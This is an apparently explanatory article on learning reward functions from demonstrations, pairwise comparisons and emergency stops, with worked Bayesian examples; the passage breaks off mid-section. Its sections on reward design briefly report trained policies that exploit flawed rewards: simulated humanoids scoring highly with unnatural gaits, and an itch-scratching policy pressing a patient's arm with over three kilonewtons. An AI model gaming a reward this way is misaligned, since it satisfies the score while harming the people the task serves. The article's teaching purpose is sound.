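# Learning a reward function from demonstrations, pairwise comparisons and emergency stops

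## Background: rewards, trajectories and noisy human choices

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a machine infers what a person wants from what the person does. It grew out of reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical score called the reward. An engineer usually writes the rule that computes the reward, but in reward learning an algorithm learns that rule from a person's feedback. The person may carry out the task to show how it should be done (a demonstration), pick the better of two runs (a comparison), or press a button to halt a run that is going wrong (an emergency stop). The oldest branch, inverse reinforcement learning, learns from demonstrations, and The Gradient's *Learning from humans* traces it to work that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published in 2000. Comparisons are now the best known of the three because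 developers use them to train large language models, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) recounts. Most of the work that compares the types of feedback comes from robotics and simulated control.

### States, trajectories and returns

Researchers usually describe the task as a Markov decision process. At each step the machine is in some state (for a household robot, its position in the room), takes an action (a move to the next square), and reaches a new state, which may depend partly on chance. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from start to end. A reward function gives each step a number, which is higher the more the person wants that step. The return of a trajectory is the sum of those numbers, often with a discount factor γ, slightly below 1. The reward at step t is multiplied by γ to the power t, so later rewards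 count for less. The goal of training is to find a policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected return.

A reward function could be any rule, so most of the theory works with a restricted kind. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, which are measurable facts about a step such as "the robot is on the rug". If φ is the list of feature values at a step and w is the list of weights, the reward for that step is w·φ, the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight. If Φ is the sum of φ over the whole trajectory, discounted if need be, the return is w·Φ. Learning what the person wants then means learning a handful of weights. But somebody has to choose the features first, and no choice of weights can make up for a feature they left out.

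### Why not write the weights by hand?

People are bad at writing down reward functions, even for tasks they do well. Abbeel and Ng gave the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. They wrote that they could drive but did not believe they could write down a reward for driving well.

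In practice, engineers design rewards by trial and error. Knox and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, asked researchers how they had chosen the rewards for driving systems they had trained, and all eight publications whose authors answered had used this method. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, observed eleven practitioners, all with advanced degrees, as they tuned the eight reward weights of Lunar Lander, a simulated game of landing a spacecraft on a pad. The five who worked without special help adjusted their weights about 50 times on average, and agents trained with the resulting weights touched down on the pad in 20% of landings. The other six also saw a score for how well their weights agreed with an expert's choices between pairs of trajectories. They still made about 44 adjustments, but their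 agents reached 63%. The groups are small and the percentages rough, but they suggest that a summary of the expert's comparisons helped.

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, found that some of these failures happen because people score each situation by how good it looks in isolation, whereas the learning algorithm maximises the total over the run. They gave 30 experts a toy world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent was meant to stay fed for as many steps as possible, but it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. The experts set four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not, and 53% of them chose rewards whose best policy was not the one they intended. Many had made this mistake. If "hungry but not thirsty" scores as highly as the fed states, for example, the best policy is to stand at the water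 and drink.

Language models can now write reward code, but designing a reward still means repeatedly proposing one, training a policy on it and revising it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared several systems that work this way. On a benchmark of simulated humanoids, nine of 67 learned policies for walking and crawling earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, but two of the paper's authors watched the behaviour and judged all nine unnatural. Scripts that hopped backwards or rocked in place scored about as well. In a simulated care task, a policy that scored well at scratching a patient's itch at one point pressed on the arm with over three kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

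A hand-written reward can still be informative despite these problems. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a machine should treat it as evidence about the reward the designer intended, interpreted in light of the situations the designer had in mind. Other human choices may also provide evidence about the intended reward.

### Feedback as a noisy choice

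In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) argued that anything a person does in front of the machine can be read as a choice that roughly maximises the reward the person has in mind. Much of the later work has adopted this view. To use a piece of behaviour as evidence, the modeller has to specify a choice set, which is the list of options the person chose from, and a grounding, which is a rule that translates each option into a trajectory. The grounding is needed because an option such as a button press has no return of its own.

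| Feedback | Choice set | Grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have produced (assumed) | The trajectory itself |
| Comparison | The two trajectories on display (shown) | The trajectory itself |
| Emergency stop | Press the button, or do nothing (assumed) | Press: the run up to that moment, then standing still until the end. Do nothing: the run as the robot would have completed it |

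The last row contains the cleverest step. A stop looks like a bare "no", but the person could have let the robot carry on and didn't, so a stop amounts to a comparison between the halted run and the full one. (Other researchers have since modelled stops with different choice sets, and demonstrations as a string of choices between single actions.)

People make mistakes, so the model gives every option some probability and gives better options more. Write G(c) for the return of the trajectory to which option c translates, given weights w. Then

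P(c | w) = exp(β · G(c)) / Σ exp(β · G(c′)),

where the sum runs over every option c′ in the choice set. The technical name is Boltzmann-rational choice. The number β, the rationality coefficient, sets the noise. At β = 0 the returns drop out and the person picks at random; as β grows, the probability piles up on the best option. Take two options whose returns differ by 1. The person picks the better one half the time at β = 0, about 73% of the time at β = 1, and over 99% of the time at β = 5. Only differences in return matter, since adding the same constant to every option cancels. And β means nothing without the scale of the reward: double all the weights and halve β, and every probability stays where it was.

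Jeon and colleagues derived the exponential form from the idea that people satisfice, meaning that they settle for an option that is good enough. Suppose that a person's choices fall short of the best available return by some amount ε on average. Of the many distributions over choices that fit this description, the one with the highest entropy, which adds no further assumptions about the person, is exactly the formula above, with a smaller β for a larger ε. This is a reason to use the formula when we know nothing more about how someone errs, but it isn't evidence that people err this way. The value of β must still be chosen or estimated. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that earlier work often set it to 1, although it can be estimated from feedback on a task with a known reward.

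The choice set can also be wrong, and this error is easier to overlook. A comparison shows both options on the screen, but for demonstrations and stops the modeller has to assume what the options were. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy wrapping because she never noticed the cheaper, fuller packet beside it. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts. They also simulated a demonstrator who considers only paths that end at the goal, in a grid where every such path touches lava. The robot assumed that the demonstrator had also considered and rejected a path that avoids the lava but never reaches the goal, so its estimate of the reward weights was badly wrong. Jeon and colleagues concede that a robot with a wrong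 model of the person may infer a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand.

### From the choice back to the reward

The formula runs from a reward to the feedback, and the machine needs the opposite direction. Bayes' rule supplies it. Start with a prior P(w), which says how plausible each candidate weighting is before any feedback. After the person chooses c,

P(w | c) = P(c | w) · P(w) / Σ P(c | w′) · P(w′),

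where the sum now runs over all candidate weightings w′. Candidates that made the observed choice likely gain probability at the expense of the rest. Further feedback of any type enters as more factors in the same product. What comes out, the posterior, is a spread of probability over rewards and not a single winner, so the machine also has a measure of how unsure it is.

Computing the posterior exactly is simple arithmetic with a few candidate rewards, but it is infeasible when the reward is a neural network, because the sum then ranges over every possible reward function and the choice set may contain every possible trajectory. Researchers instead find the single best-fitting reward or approximate the posterior. For example, *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) trains one network to produce an approximate posterior from several types of feedback at once.

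A useful simplification comes from letting β grow without limit. A person who never errs picks an option only if nothing else in the choice set beats it, so each choice c becomes a set of inequalities: G(c) ≥ G(c′) for every other option c′. With a linear reward, as Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, write it, each of these reads

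w · (Φ⁺ − Φ⁻) ≥ 0,

where Φ⁺ holds the feature totals of the chosen trajectory and Φ⁻ those of the rejected one. Geometrically, the inequality cuts the space of weightings with a flat plane through the origin and keeps one side. The weightings that survive every cut form the feasible region. A comparison makes one cut and so does a stop, while a demonstration makes one for each alternative the person passed over.

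This version is easy to picture and compute, but a single mistaken answer can permanently eliminate the true reward. It also treats ties differently from Bayes' rule. If a candidate reward gives the chosen option the same score as another, the inequality holds and the candidate is kept without penalty. But a person indifferent between the two would have picked that option only half the time. Ghosal and colleagues show that the posterior accounts for this by dividing the candidate's probability, in the limit, by the number of options tied for best.

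### Stops are not corrections

In a correction, as Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) describe it in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, a person intervenes because the robot is failing or about to fail, and then modifies its behaviour so that it succeeds. An emergency stop consists only of the intervention. It interrupts the robot and, as Baur and colleagues put it, typically marks the behaviour as unacceptable without specifying what would have been best instead.

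Corrections and emergency stops differ in their choice sets. In Jeon and colleagues' treatment, a person who pushes a robot arm off its course has chosen one push from all possible pushes, and the grounding smoothly deforms the rest of the planned path to fit that push. A simpler interpretation treats the corrected path as preferred to the original in a pairwise comparison. Both interpretations give the robot an example of a better path, whereas a stop only lets it compare its plan with standing still.

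The replacement isn't necessarily a perfect demonstration, though. In a simulated teleoperation study with eight participants, *Q-OIL* (2026) compared each human action in a correction with the action the robot had been about to take. The human's action was better in only 51.8% to 69.9% of cases.

The terminology is inconsistent. Kaufmann and colleagues reserve "correction" for a repair after the run is over and call a live takeover an "intervention", while Wang and colleagues call the live takeover a "correction". The least confusing convention is to call any interruption an "intervention", and to classify it as a "correction" if the person supplied replacement behaviour and a "stop" if they did not.

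### A robot near a rug

Jeon and colleagues illustrate their formalism with a robot that crosses a small grid with a rug in the way. A simplified version is enough to compare the three types of feedback on the same numbers. The reward depends only on whether the robot reaches the goal and whether it crosses the rug. Each feature counts once per trajectory, with no discounting. There are four trajectories: in A the robot goes round the rug to the goal, in B it goes straight across the rug to the goal, in C it stays put, and in D it crosses the rug but never reaches the goal.

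The robot considers three weightings of (goal, rug) and at first gives each a probability of one third. Under H1, (2, −3), the person wants the goal reached but cares more about avoiding the rug. Under H2, (2, 0), the person wants the goal reached and doesn't care about the rug. Under H3, (0, −3), the person cares only about avoiding the rug. H1 is correct, but the robot doesn't know this. Multiplying each trajectory's features by the weights and adding the results gives its return. For example, B's return under H1 is 2 − 3 = −1.

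| Trajectory | Goal reached | Rug crossed | Return under H1 (true) | Return under H2 | Return under H3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: round the rug to the goal | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| B: across the rug to the goal | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 | −3 |
| C: stays put | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D: across the rug, no goal | 0 | 1 | −3 | 0 | −3 |

For simplicity, we assume the person always presses the button before the robot touches the rug. A halted run therefore has not reached a goal or crossed the rug, so it counts as C. A later press would leave the robot on the rug, and the run would have different features and a different return.

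In the table, A and B tie under H2, as do C and D. Under H3, A ties with C, and B with D. Only H1 ranks all four strictly. A is best, or tied for best, under every candidate, so in this room the robot could take route A without learning anything about the person. But if somebody moves a sofa and blocks the way round, the robot should cross the rug under H2, for a return of 2, and stay where it is under H1 and H3.

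## Learning from a demonstration

The first attempts to recover a reward from behaviour assumed a demonstrator who never errs. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) sought to extract a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to model how people and animals learn, and to give a machine a reward it could use to behave well at a particular task. A machine could also copy the behaviour directly, but a reward is often a much shorter description, and it still applies when the surroundings change.

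Ng and Russell began by describing every reward function for which a given policy is optimal. There are many, always including a reward of zero everywhere, under which all policies are equally good. They then chose the one under which the demonstrated behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This method works badly for real people, whose demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor, and who care about things the features leave out. There may be no sensible reward under which such a demonstration is clearly better than the alternatives.

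Two papers used probability to address this problem. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) combined prior knowledge with the evidence of the expert's actions to get a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single reward. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) considered all the distributions over trajectories that have the same average feature totals as the demonstrations, and chose the most random one. The result is the Boltzmann formula, with whole trajectories as the options. Both papers allow for mistakes, but they describe the person's choice differently, and researchers still use both descriptions.

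### Whole trajectories or single actions

In the trajectory model, the person picks one complete trajectory ξ out of all possible trajectories:

P(ξ | w) = exp(β · G(ξ)) / Σ exp(β · G(ξ′)),

where the sum runs over every trajectory ξ′. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still uses this model, with β fixed at 1.

In the per-action model, the person makes a fresh choice at every state along the way. Each action a in state s has a value Q(s, a), which is the return the person can expect after taking that action and then carrying on. The probability of the demonstration is a product with one factor per step:

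P(ξ | w) = Π exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, b)),

where the product runs over the states and actions of the demonstration, and the sum in each factor runs over the actions b available in that state.

Papers differ on what "carrying on" means. Baur and colleagues, following Ramachandran and Amir, use the optimal Q, which assumes that every later choice will be perfect. Ghosal and colleagues use a "soft" Q, which assumes that the person will go on choosing noisily. At β = 1 the soft version follows from two equations, which an algorithm applies backwards from the last step:

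V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), and Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)].

Here r is the reward for the step, E[V(s′)] is the average value of the next state, and V is a smoothed maximum over the values of all the actions, used in place of the best action's value.

The difference matters even in simple tasks. Suppose a robot can go through a left door into a corridor with one exit, or through a right door into a hall with three exits, and each exit is worth 1. The optimal Q is 1 for both doors, so the model predicts an even split. The soft value of the hall is log(3e), or about 2.1, so with the soft Q the model predicts that a person at β = 1 goes right 75% of the time. The trajectory model also gives 75%, because three of the four equally good trajectories go right. Going left is therefore mildly surprising under the soft Q, and the robot will look for a reward that explains it. The robot would have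 no reason to do this with the optimal Q, which makes both doors equally likely.

It isn't obvious which of these models describes people better. Ziebart and colleagues compared them on one kind of task, predicting the routes of real drivers, and found a small difference. On average, the trajectory model's predicted routes matched 78.8% of the route the driver took, against 77.3% for a per-action model based on Ramachandran and Amir's.

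### What happens when outcomes depend on chance

The trajectory model has a more serious problem when outcomes depend partly on luck. A person who chooses to gamble can't choose whether they win, so, as Ghosal and colleagues note, nobody can select a specific trajectory in advance.

Take a task with one decision. The safe action pays 1, and a gamble pays +4 or −4 with equal odds. The gamble is worth 0 on average, so a sensible person usually plays safe. At β = 1 the two models give these probabilities:

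| Outcome | Trajectory model | Per-action model |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Gamble and win | 0.95 | 0.13 |
| Gamble and lose | 0.0003 | 0.13 |

The per-action model gives the gamble a total probability of 0.27, split evenly between winning and losing. The trajectory model gives a winning gamble a probability of 0.95, which no person could achieve, because anyone who gambles loses half the time. Multiplying each trajectory's weight by the probability of its chance events only lowers this to 0.91. Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the model treats the person as able to secure good luck by giving up some return. Securing a one-in-two outcome means giving up only log 2, about 0.7 units, which a large enough prize outweighs. In their example, a shortcut leads with equal odds to a reward of 1 or a penalty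 of 100, and for some discount factors the model still predicts that the person will take it.

The trajectory model causes errors when the robot uses it to infer the reward from the person's choices. Suppose the person makes the safe choice, and the robot is comparing the true reward with a rival under which winning the gamble is worth 0 instead of 4. The trajectory model gives the safe choice a probability of 0.05 under the true reward and 0.73 under the rival, so one sensible decision favors the rival by about 15 to 1. The per-action model gives probabilities of 0.73 and 0.95, which favor the rival by only 1.3 to 1. A robot that uses the trajectory model would conclude from ordinary caution that the person hardly values the prize.

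Ziebart proposed a fix in 2010, which *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes as making each action independent of later states, so that the model can no longer base an action on chance outcomes that haven't happened yet. This version, maximum causal entropy, leads to the per-action model with the soft Q. When outcomes are deterministic, it gives exactly the same probabilities as the trajectory model, because each action's probability is exp(Q − V), and Q is the step's reward plus the V of the next state. Ignoring discounting, multiplying these probabilities along the trajectory cancels every intermediate V and leaves exp(return − V(start)). The trajectory model is therefore safe for a robot arm whose motion is nearly deterministic, but I would not use it for driving in traffic or other tasks with real uncertainty about outcomes.

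### The cost of the normalising sum

The denominator of the trajectory model, also called the partition function, is the hard part to compute. With four possible moves at each of 20 steps, it has more than a trillion terms. An algorithm can't leave it out, because it depends on the weights. Without it, the best-fitting reward would be whichever one gave the demonstration the highest return, even if it gave every other trajectory that same return.

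In a small task with known dynamics, the backward equations can compute the logarithm of the whole sum without listing any trajectories, because the cancellation above shows that this logarithm equals V(start). For a grid of 100 squares, 20 steps and four moves, that takes 8,000 small calculations. But the algorithm has to repeat them for every reward it considers, and they aren't possible in this form when the states are continuous or the dynamics are unknown.

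Many methods avoid computing the sum and estimate only its effect on the weights. With a linear reward, the weights move in the direction of the demonstration's feature totals minus the totals expected under the current weights. In the example of the robot near the rug, both weights start at zero. All four trajectories are then equally likely, so the expected totals are 0.5 for the goal and 0.5 for the rug. A demonstration of route A has totals of 1 and 0. The difference is (0.5, −0.5), so the algorithm raises the goal weight and lowers the rug weight, then recomputes the expected totals. If A is the only demonstration, the weights keep growing in magnitude, because only infinite weights would give A a probability of 1. A prior or a penalty on large weights keeps them finite.

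Estimating the expected totals requires a sample of trajectories. Importance sampling draws them from a convenient distribution and weights each one by exp(return) divided by its probability of being drawn. Gleave and Toyer describe guided cost learning, which improves the sampler after each change to the reward by using a few steps of reinforcement learning to move it towards trajectories with high return under the new reward. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on this method. *rePIRL* (2026) applies a similar approach to language models, where there are too many possible texts to compute an exact sum. It trains a policy together with the reward and uses the policy's outputs as the sample.

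A sample of trajectories can be very small if they are well chosen. In *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*, Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025) start with weights near zero and use an optimal-control solver to find the best trajectory under them. They then look for a change to the weights that makes the demonstration more probable relative to the trajectories generated so far, giving more influence to those more likely under the current weights. Before accepting the change, they run the solver with the changed weights and check that the new trajectory is closer to the demonstration, in cost or in features. If it isn't, they reduce the change to a quarter of its size and try again.

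Mehrdad and colleagues tested this on a simulated point that had to reach a target past one, four or five obstacles, keeping only the latest generated trajectory at each round. The method converged in six, two and two rounds respectively. Two earlier methods each began with 20 noisy variations on the demonstration. One never learned to avoid the obstacles, and the other gave avoidance so much weight in the four-obstacle scene that the point got stuck behind the obstacles from some starting positions. The demonstrations came from the same solver, run with known weights, so these tests don't show how the method handles clumsy human ones. Mehrdad and colleagues also acknowledge that, as with every method that samples, some trajectory outside the sample may be more probable than the demonstration, and the algorithm cannot detect this.

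The per-action model needs only a short sum at each state, but it also needs Q, which is computed by solving the task again for every candidate reward. Baur and colleagues avoid this by training a network to estimate Q alongside the reward. On three small grid tasks with several types of simulated feedback, their method took about 5 seconds per run, compared with about 155 seconds for a standard sampling method that solves the task each time.

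### One demonstration near the rug

The rug example has only four trajectories, so the sum is easy. Suppose the person shows the robot route A, round the rug to the goal, and β = 1. Under H1, the true weighting, the four returns are 2, −1, 0 and −3. The probability of A is

e² / (e² + e⁻¹ + e⁰ + e⁻³) = 7.39 / 8.81 = 0.839.

The same calculation gives the other candidates' likelihoods, and Bayes' rule turns all three into a posterior:

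| Candidate (goal, rug) | Prior | Likelihood of A | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 (2, −3), true | 0.33 | 0.839 | 0.48 |
| H2 (2, 0) | 0.33 | 0.440 | 0.25 |
| H3 (0, −3) | 0.33 | 0.476 | 0.27 |

H1 is ahead, but the robot still thinks it slightly more likely than not that H1 is wrong. A more careful demonstrator would barely change that. As β grows, the likelihoods approach 1, 0.5 and 0.5, because A ties for best with B under H2 and with C under H3. The posterior for H1 can therefore never exceed 0.50 after a single demonstration of A. A second demonstration of A at β = 1 would help more, raising it to 0.63. (Real demonstrators may be much clumsier than β = 1 implies, in which case β has to be fitted.)

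One demonstration implies several comparisons. A person who demonstrates A has chosen it over B, C and D, and if the person never errs, each of these choices gives an inequality. A and B differ only in the rug, so preferring A means the rug's weight is zero or negative. A and C differ only in the goal, so the goal's weight is zero or positive. The inequality for D follows from the other two. Jeon and colleagues draw the same contrast in their own rug example, where a comparison between two paths that both reach the goal gives no information about the goal, while a demonstration does because some of the rejected paths don't reach it.

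But a demonstration provides less evidence than three separate answers. If we multiply the probabilities of preferring A to B, A to C and A to D, as though the person had judged each pair independently, we count a single act more than once, and the posterior for H1 is 0.50 instead of 0.48. The error is small with three alternatives.

A demonstration is informative mostly about the states it passes through. The per-action likelihood has a factor for each state the person visited. Other states affect it only through the values of the actions the person rejected. Suppose the room also has a puddle in a far corner. If none of the trajectories in the choice set touches the puddle, its weight cancels out and the robot learns nothing about it. If some do, the person's failure to go there is weak evidence about the weight, since the corner may have been out of the way. Baur and colleagues saw this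 pattern in a simulated grid, where their estimates from two demonstrations were confident along the demonstrated paths but left large regions undetermined. More demonstrations from other starting points would fill in some of these regions, but no number of demonstrations can tell certain rewards apart.

### When the person could not have done better

All of this depends on which trajectories are included in the denominator. The robot usually assumes that the person could have produced any of them, which is often false. The shopper who never noticed the cheaper peanuts was choosing from fewer trajectories than the robot assumed, and so is anyone struggling with a difficult joystick.

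This can do harm even in the rug example. Suppose the joystick is too coarse to steer the robot round the rug, and the person has to keep the robot moving. The only possible demonstrations are B, across the rug to the goal, and D, across the rug and no further. The person shows B because it is the less bad of the two. A robot that accounts for the person's limits ends up with posteriors of 0.39, 0.39 and 0.22 for H1, H2 and H3. A robot that assumes all four trajectories were available treats B as a choice over going round the rug, and ends up with 0.08, 0.87 and 0.05. It concludes that the person probably doesn't care about the rug. When the sofa later blocks the way round, this robot drives across the rug, for a true return of −1, while the first robot stays where it is, for a return of 0.

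Freedman and colleagues measured which errors of this kind do the most damage. In four simulated grids with lava and a goal, a simulated person always gave the best demonstration in their own choice set, while the robot interpreted it as a choice from a different set. The regret below is how much less true return the robot earned than it would have using the person's actual set, so a negative number means the error helped. "Best trajectory" means the best in either set under the true reward.

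| Could the person produce the best trajectory? | The robot's assumed set | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too small | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too large | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some real options missing, some false ones added | −0.001 |
| No | Too large | 0.228 |
| No | Some real options missing, some false ones added | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, because a wrong belief often leads to the same route as a right one. The mean in the last row comes from a few very bad outcomes, the worst with a regret of 24.7. These can happen because the person's choice may be the worst option in the robot's assumed set. In one case, the person had only bad paths to choose from and picked the one with slightly less lava. Every alternative in the robot's set was shorter and had less lava, so the robot inferred that the person liked both lava and long journeys. This can't happen if the robot's set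 contains all the person's real options and at least one of them is worse than the person's choice.

Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest erring towards a large assumed set. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend the opposite. In their example, a person tries to make a robot arm carry coffee upright but can't control it well enough to avoid spilling some. If the robot compares this attempt with every possible trajectory, it infers that the person wants coffee spilled. They prove that, when the person always picks the best available option, assuming too large a set can make the robot certain of a wrong reward. If the robot assumes only options the person really has, it never rules out the true reward, and at worst it learns nothing.

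The robot still has to guess what those options are. Waiting for the person to demonstrate them is slow. If two options have returns that differ by 1 and β = 5, the chance of seeing the worse one in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%. Jonnavittula and Losey instead generate alternatives from the demonstration by adding small errors, using fewer joystick commands or holding the commands steadier. They tested this with ten students, who used a two-axis joystick to guide a seven-jointed arm through three tasks that the controls made impossible to do properly. The method recovered the intended reward more accurately than one that treated every trajectory as available, and the robot's behaviour had lower regret.

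I think the two recommendations mostly apply to different people. In Freedman and colleagues' results, a set that was too large did no harm on average when the person could produce the best trajectory, and some harm when they couldn't. Jonnavittula and Losey chose tasks in which nobody could produce it. A large set is therefore a reasonable default for a skilled demonstrator with good controls, and a set built around the demonstration is better for someone whose controls limit what they can demonstrate. But the smaller set is safe only if its alternatives are things the person could have done. If the robot guesses wrong, leaving out real options and adding impossible ones, the last row of the table applies.

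## Learning from a comparison of two trajectories

Learning from a demonstration requires a person who can do the task and a robot that can infer what else the person might have done. Comparisons require neither, so they also work for behaviour that people can recognise but not perform. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips.

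### The Bradley–Terry model

With only two options in the choice set, the general choice rule has two terms in its denominator:

P(A over B | w) = exp(β · G(A)) / (exp(β · G(A)) + exp(β · G(B))).

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(β · G(A)) gives

P(A over B | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (G(A) − G(B)))).

The two returns now appear only as a difference. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 to rank items from paired comparisons. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings used in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

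If the reward is linear, a feature with the same total in both trajectories doesn't affect the difference in return, so the answer gives no evidence about that feature's weight. The model also takes much less computation than the trajectory model of a demonstration, because it sums over only two trajectories.

### "A over B" near the rug

Suppose the robot shows the person two routes to the goal, route A around the rug and route B across it. The person picks A, and β = 1.

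| Candidate (goal, rug) | Return of A minus return of B | Likelihood of "A over B" | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 (2, −3), true | 3 | 0.953 | 0.40 |
| H2 (2, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| H3 (0, −3) | 3 | 0.953 | 0.40 |

H2 becomes less probable because it implies that the person doesn't care about the rug. H1 and H3 stay equally probable because they differ only on the goal, which both trajectories reach. Repeating the question wouldn't separate them. After ten identical answers, H2 would be below 0.1%, and H1 and H3 would each be just under 50%.

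The robot needs a different pair to learn about the goal. Routes A and C differ only in whether the robot reaches it, and the answer "A over C" has likelihoods of 0.881, 0.881 and 0.5. Together the two answers give posteriors of 0.48, 0.25 and 0.27, the same as one demonstration of A would give. They match because the room has one trajectory for every combination of goal and rug. The probability of the demonstration is therefore the product of a factor for the goal and a factor for the rug, and these factors are the probabilities of the two answers. With ten features of this kind and a trajectory for every combination, one demonstration would give as much information as ten comparisons, provided the person was equally careful with both.

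### What the choice of pair controls

The choice of pair determines which weights the answer can give information about and how hard the question is. An easy question isn't necessarily a good one. In the rug room, the easiest question is A against D, the best trajectory against the worst, but all three candidates predict that the person will pick A. The answer therefore barely changes their probabilities, which end at 0.35, 0.31 and 0.34.

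Near-ties have the opposite problem. If the two returns are almost equal under the true reward, the answer is close to a coin flip. A pair is most useful when the candidate reward functions predict different answers but the person has a clear preference. Several algorithms search for such pairs. *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), for example, learns from past answers to avoid clips that people struggle to tell apart.

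Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025), in *DAPPER*, measured how often people struggle to compare two trajectories. They showed five participants 105 pairs of videos of a simulated four-legged robot and asked which robot's body height and tilt were closer to those in a reference video. Participants could also answer "Can't decide". They gave this answer about 60% of the time when the two robots were almost equally far from the reference, and never when the gap exceeded 0.4 on the paper's normalised scale. When they chose a robot, they were right more than 80% of the time at every level of difficulty. Because everyone had the same reference to match, the experiment measured how well people see differences, not how firmly they hold preferences of their own.

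The distinction matters when deciding what to do with undecided answers, which the Bradley–Terry model doesn't include as an outcome. Christiano and colleagues let people mark two clips as equally good or as impossible to compare. They discarded the second kind of answer but trained on the first, counting it as half a vote for each clip. This pushes the two clips towards the same predicted return, which is correct if the person saw the difference and didn't mind it. But if they missed a slight tilt of the robot's body, the reward model learns that tilt doesn't matter. Kadokawa and colleagues use undecided answers only to train a second network that predicts which pairs people can decide.

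### Training a reward network on short clips

Watching thousands of complete runs would take too long, so Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds. Their system ran three processes at once. The first trained a policy by trial and error, using rewards from a neural network instead of from the task. The second cut pairs of clips from the policy's attempts and sent them to a person to compare. The third retrained the reward network on all the answers so far. The network scores each step, and the sum of the scores over a clip replaces the return in the Bradley–Terry formula.

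Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for each answer is −log P(the answer the person gave). The loss is 0.05 if the network gave that answer a probability of 0.95, but 3.0 if it gave a probability of 0.05. Expected answers therefore change the network little. A surprising answer raises the score of every step in the chosen clip and lowers the score of every step in the other. The change is equal for all the steps in a clip because the person judged the clip as a whole. Only overlap with other clips can show which steps mattered to the choice. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to add some of the missing detail by having people also label the reasons for their choice, which the network learns to predict.

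Christiano and colleagues made two other adjustments to the basic model. They shifted the scores to average zero, which they could do because adding the same constant to every step's score has no effect on a comparison between clips of equal length. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. Without this assumption, one mistake on an easy pair can badly distort the learned reward. If the two clips' scores differ by 10, the Bradley–Terry model gives the wrong answer a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and training will change the reward to make that answer more probable. With the assumption, the model gives every answer a probability of at least 5%.

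| Task | Human answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 per task | Nearly matched training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Learned a lot in most games and matched or beat training on the true reward in some, but never passed the first level of Qbert |
| Backflips | 900 | Flipped and landed upright repeatedly |

People took three to five seconds per answer on average, so even the Atari games needed only about five hours of human time each. The robot-task results come from a single run per task, and the authors supplied the answers for the backflips.

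Christiano and colleagues also used simulated answers to test which parts of the design mattered. Collecting all the comparisons at the start worked badly, because the policy later reached situations that weren't in the reward network's training data. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, which led to very long rallies. On the robot tasks, single frames worked much worse than clips. The network learned more per answer from longer clips but less per frame, and the researchers chose the shortest clips for which people didn't spend most of their time working out what was happening.

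Developers now use the same objective on pairs of responses to a prompt, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as the most common way to train reward models for language models. Some recent work in robotics uses a different objective. *Robometer* (2026) trains a general reward model for robots partly on comparisons, but its network takes both videos as input and predicts which one the person prefers, whereas Bradley–Terry training scores each video separately. On unfamiliar test data, the joint prediction raised the model's rank correlation with the correct order of trajectories from 0.325 to 0.655. But a joint prediction doesn't give a single trajectory a score, so *Robometer* has separate outputs for task progress and success.

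### Do people judge the clip or what comes next?

In Enduro, an Atari racing game, the agent trained on human comparisons of clips did better than one trained by the same algorithm on the game's real score. Christiano and colleagues explain that people tended to favour any progress towards passing another car, so their choices evidently reflected more than the points scored in each clip.

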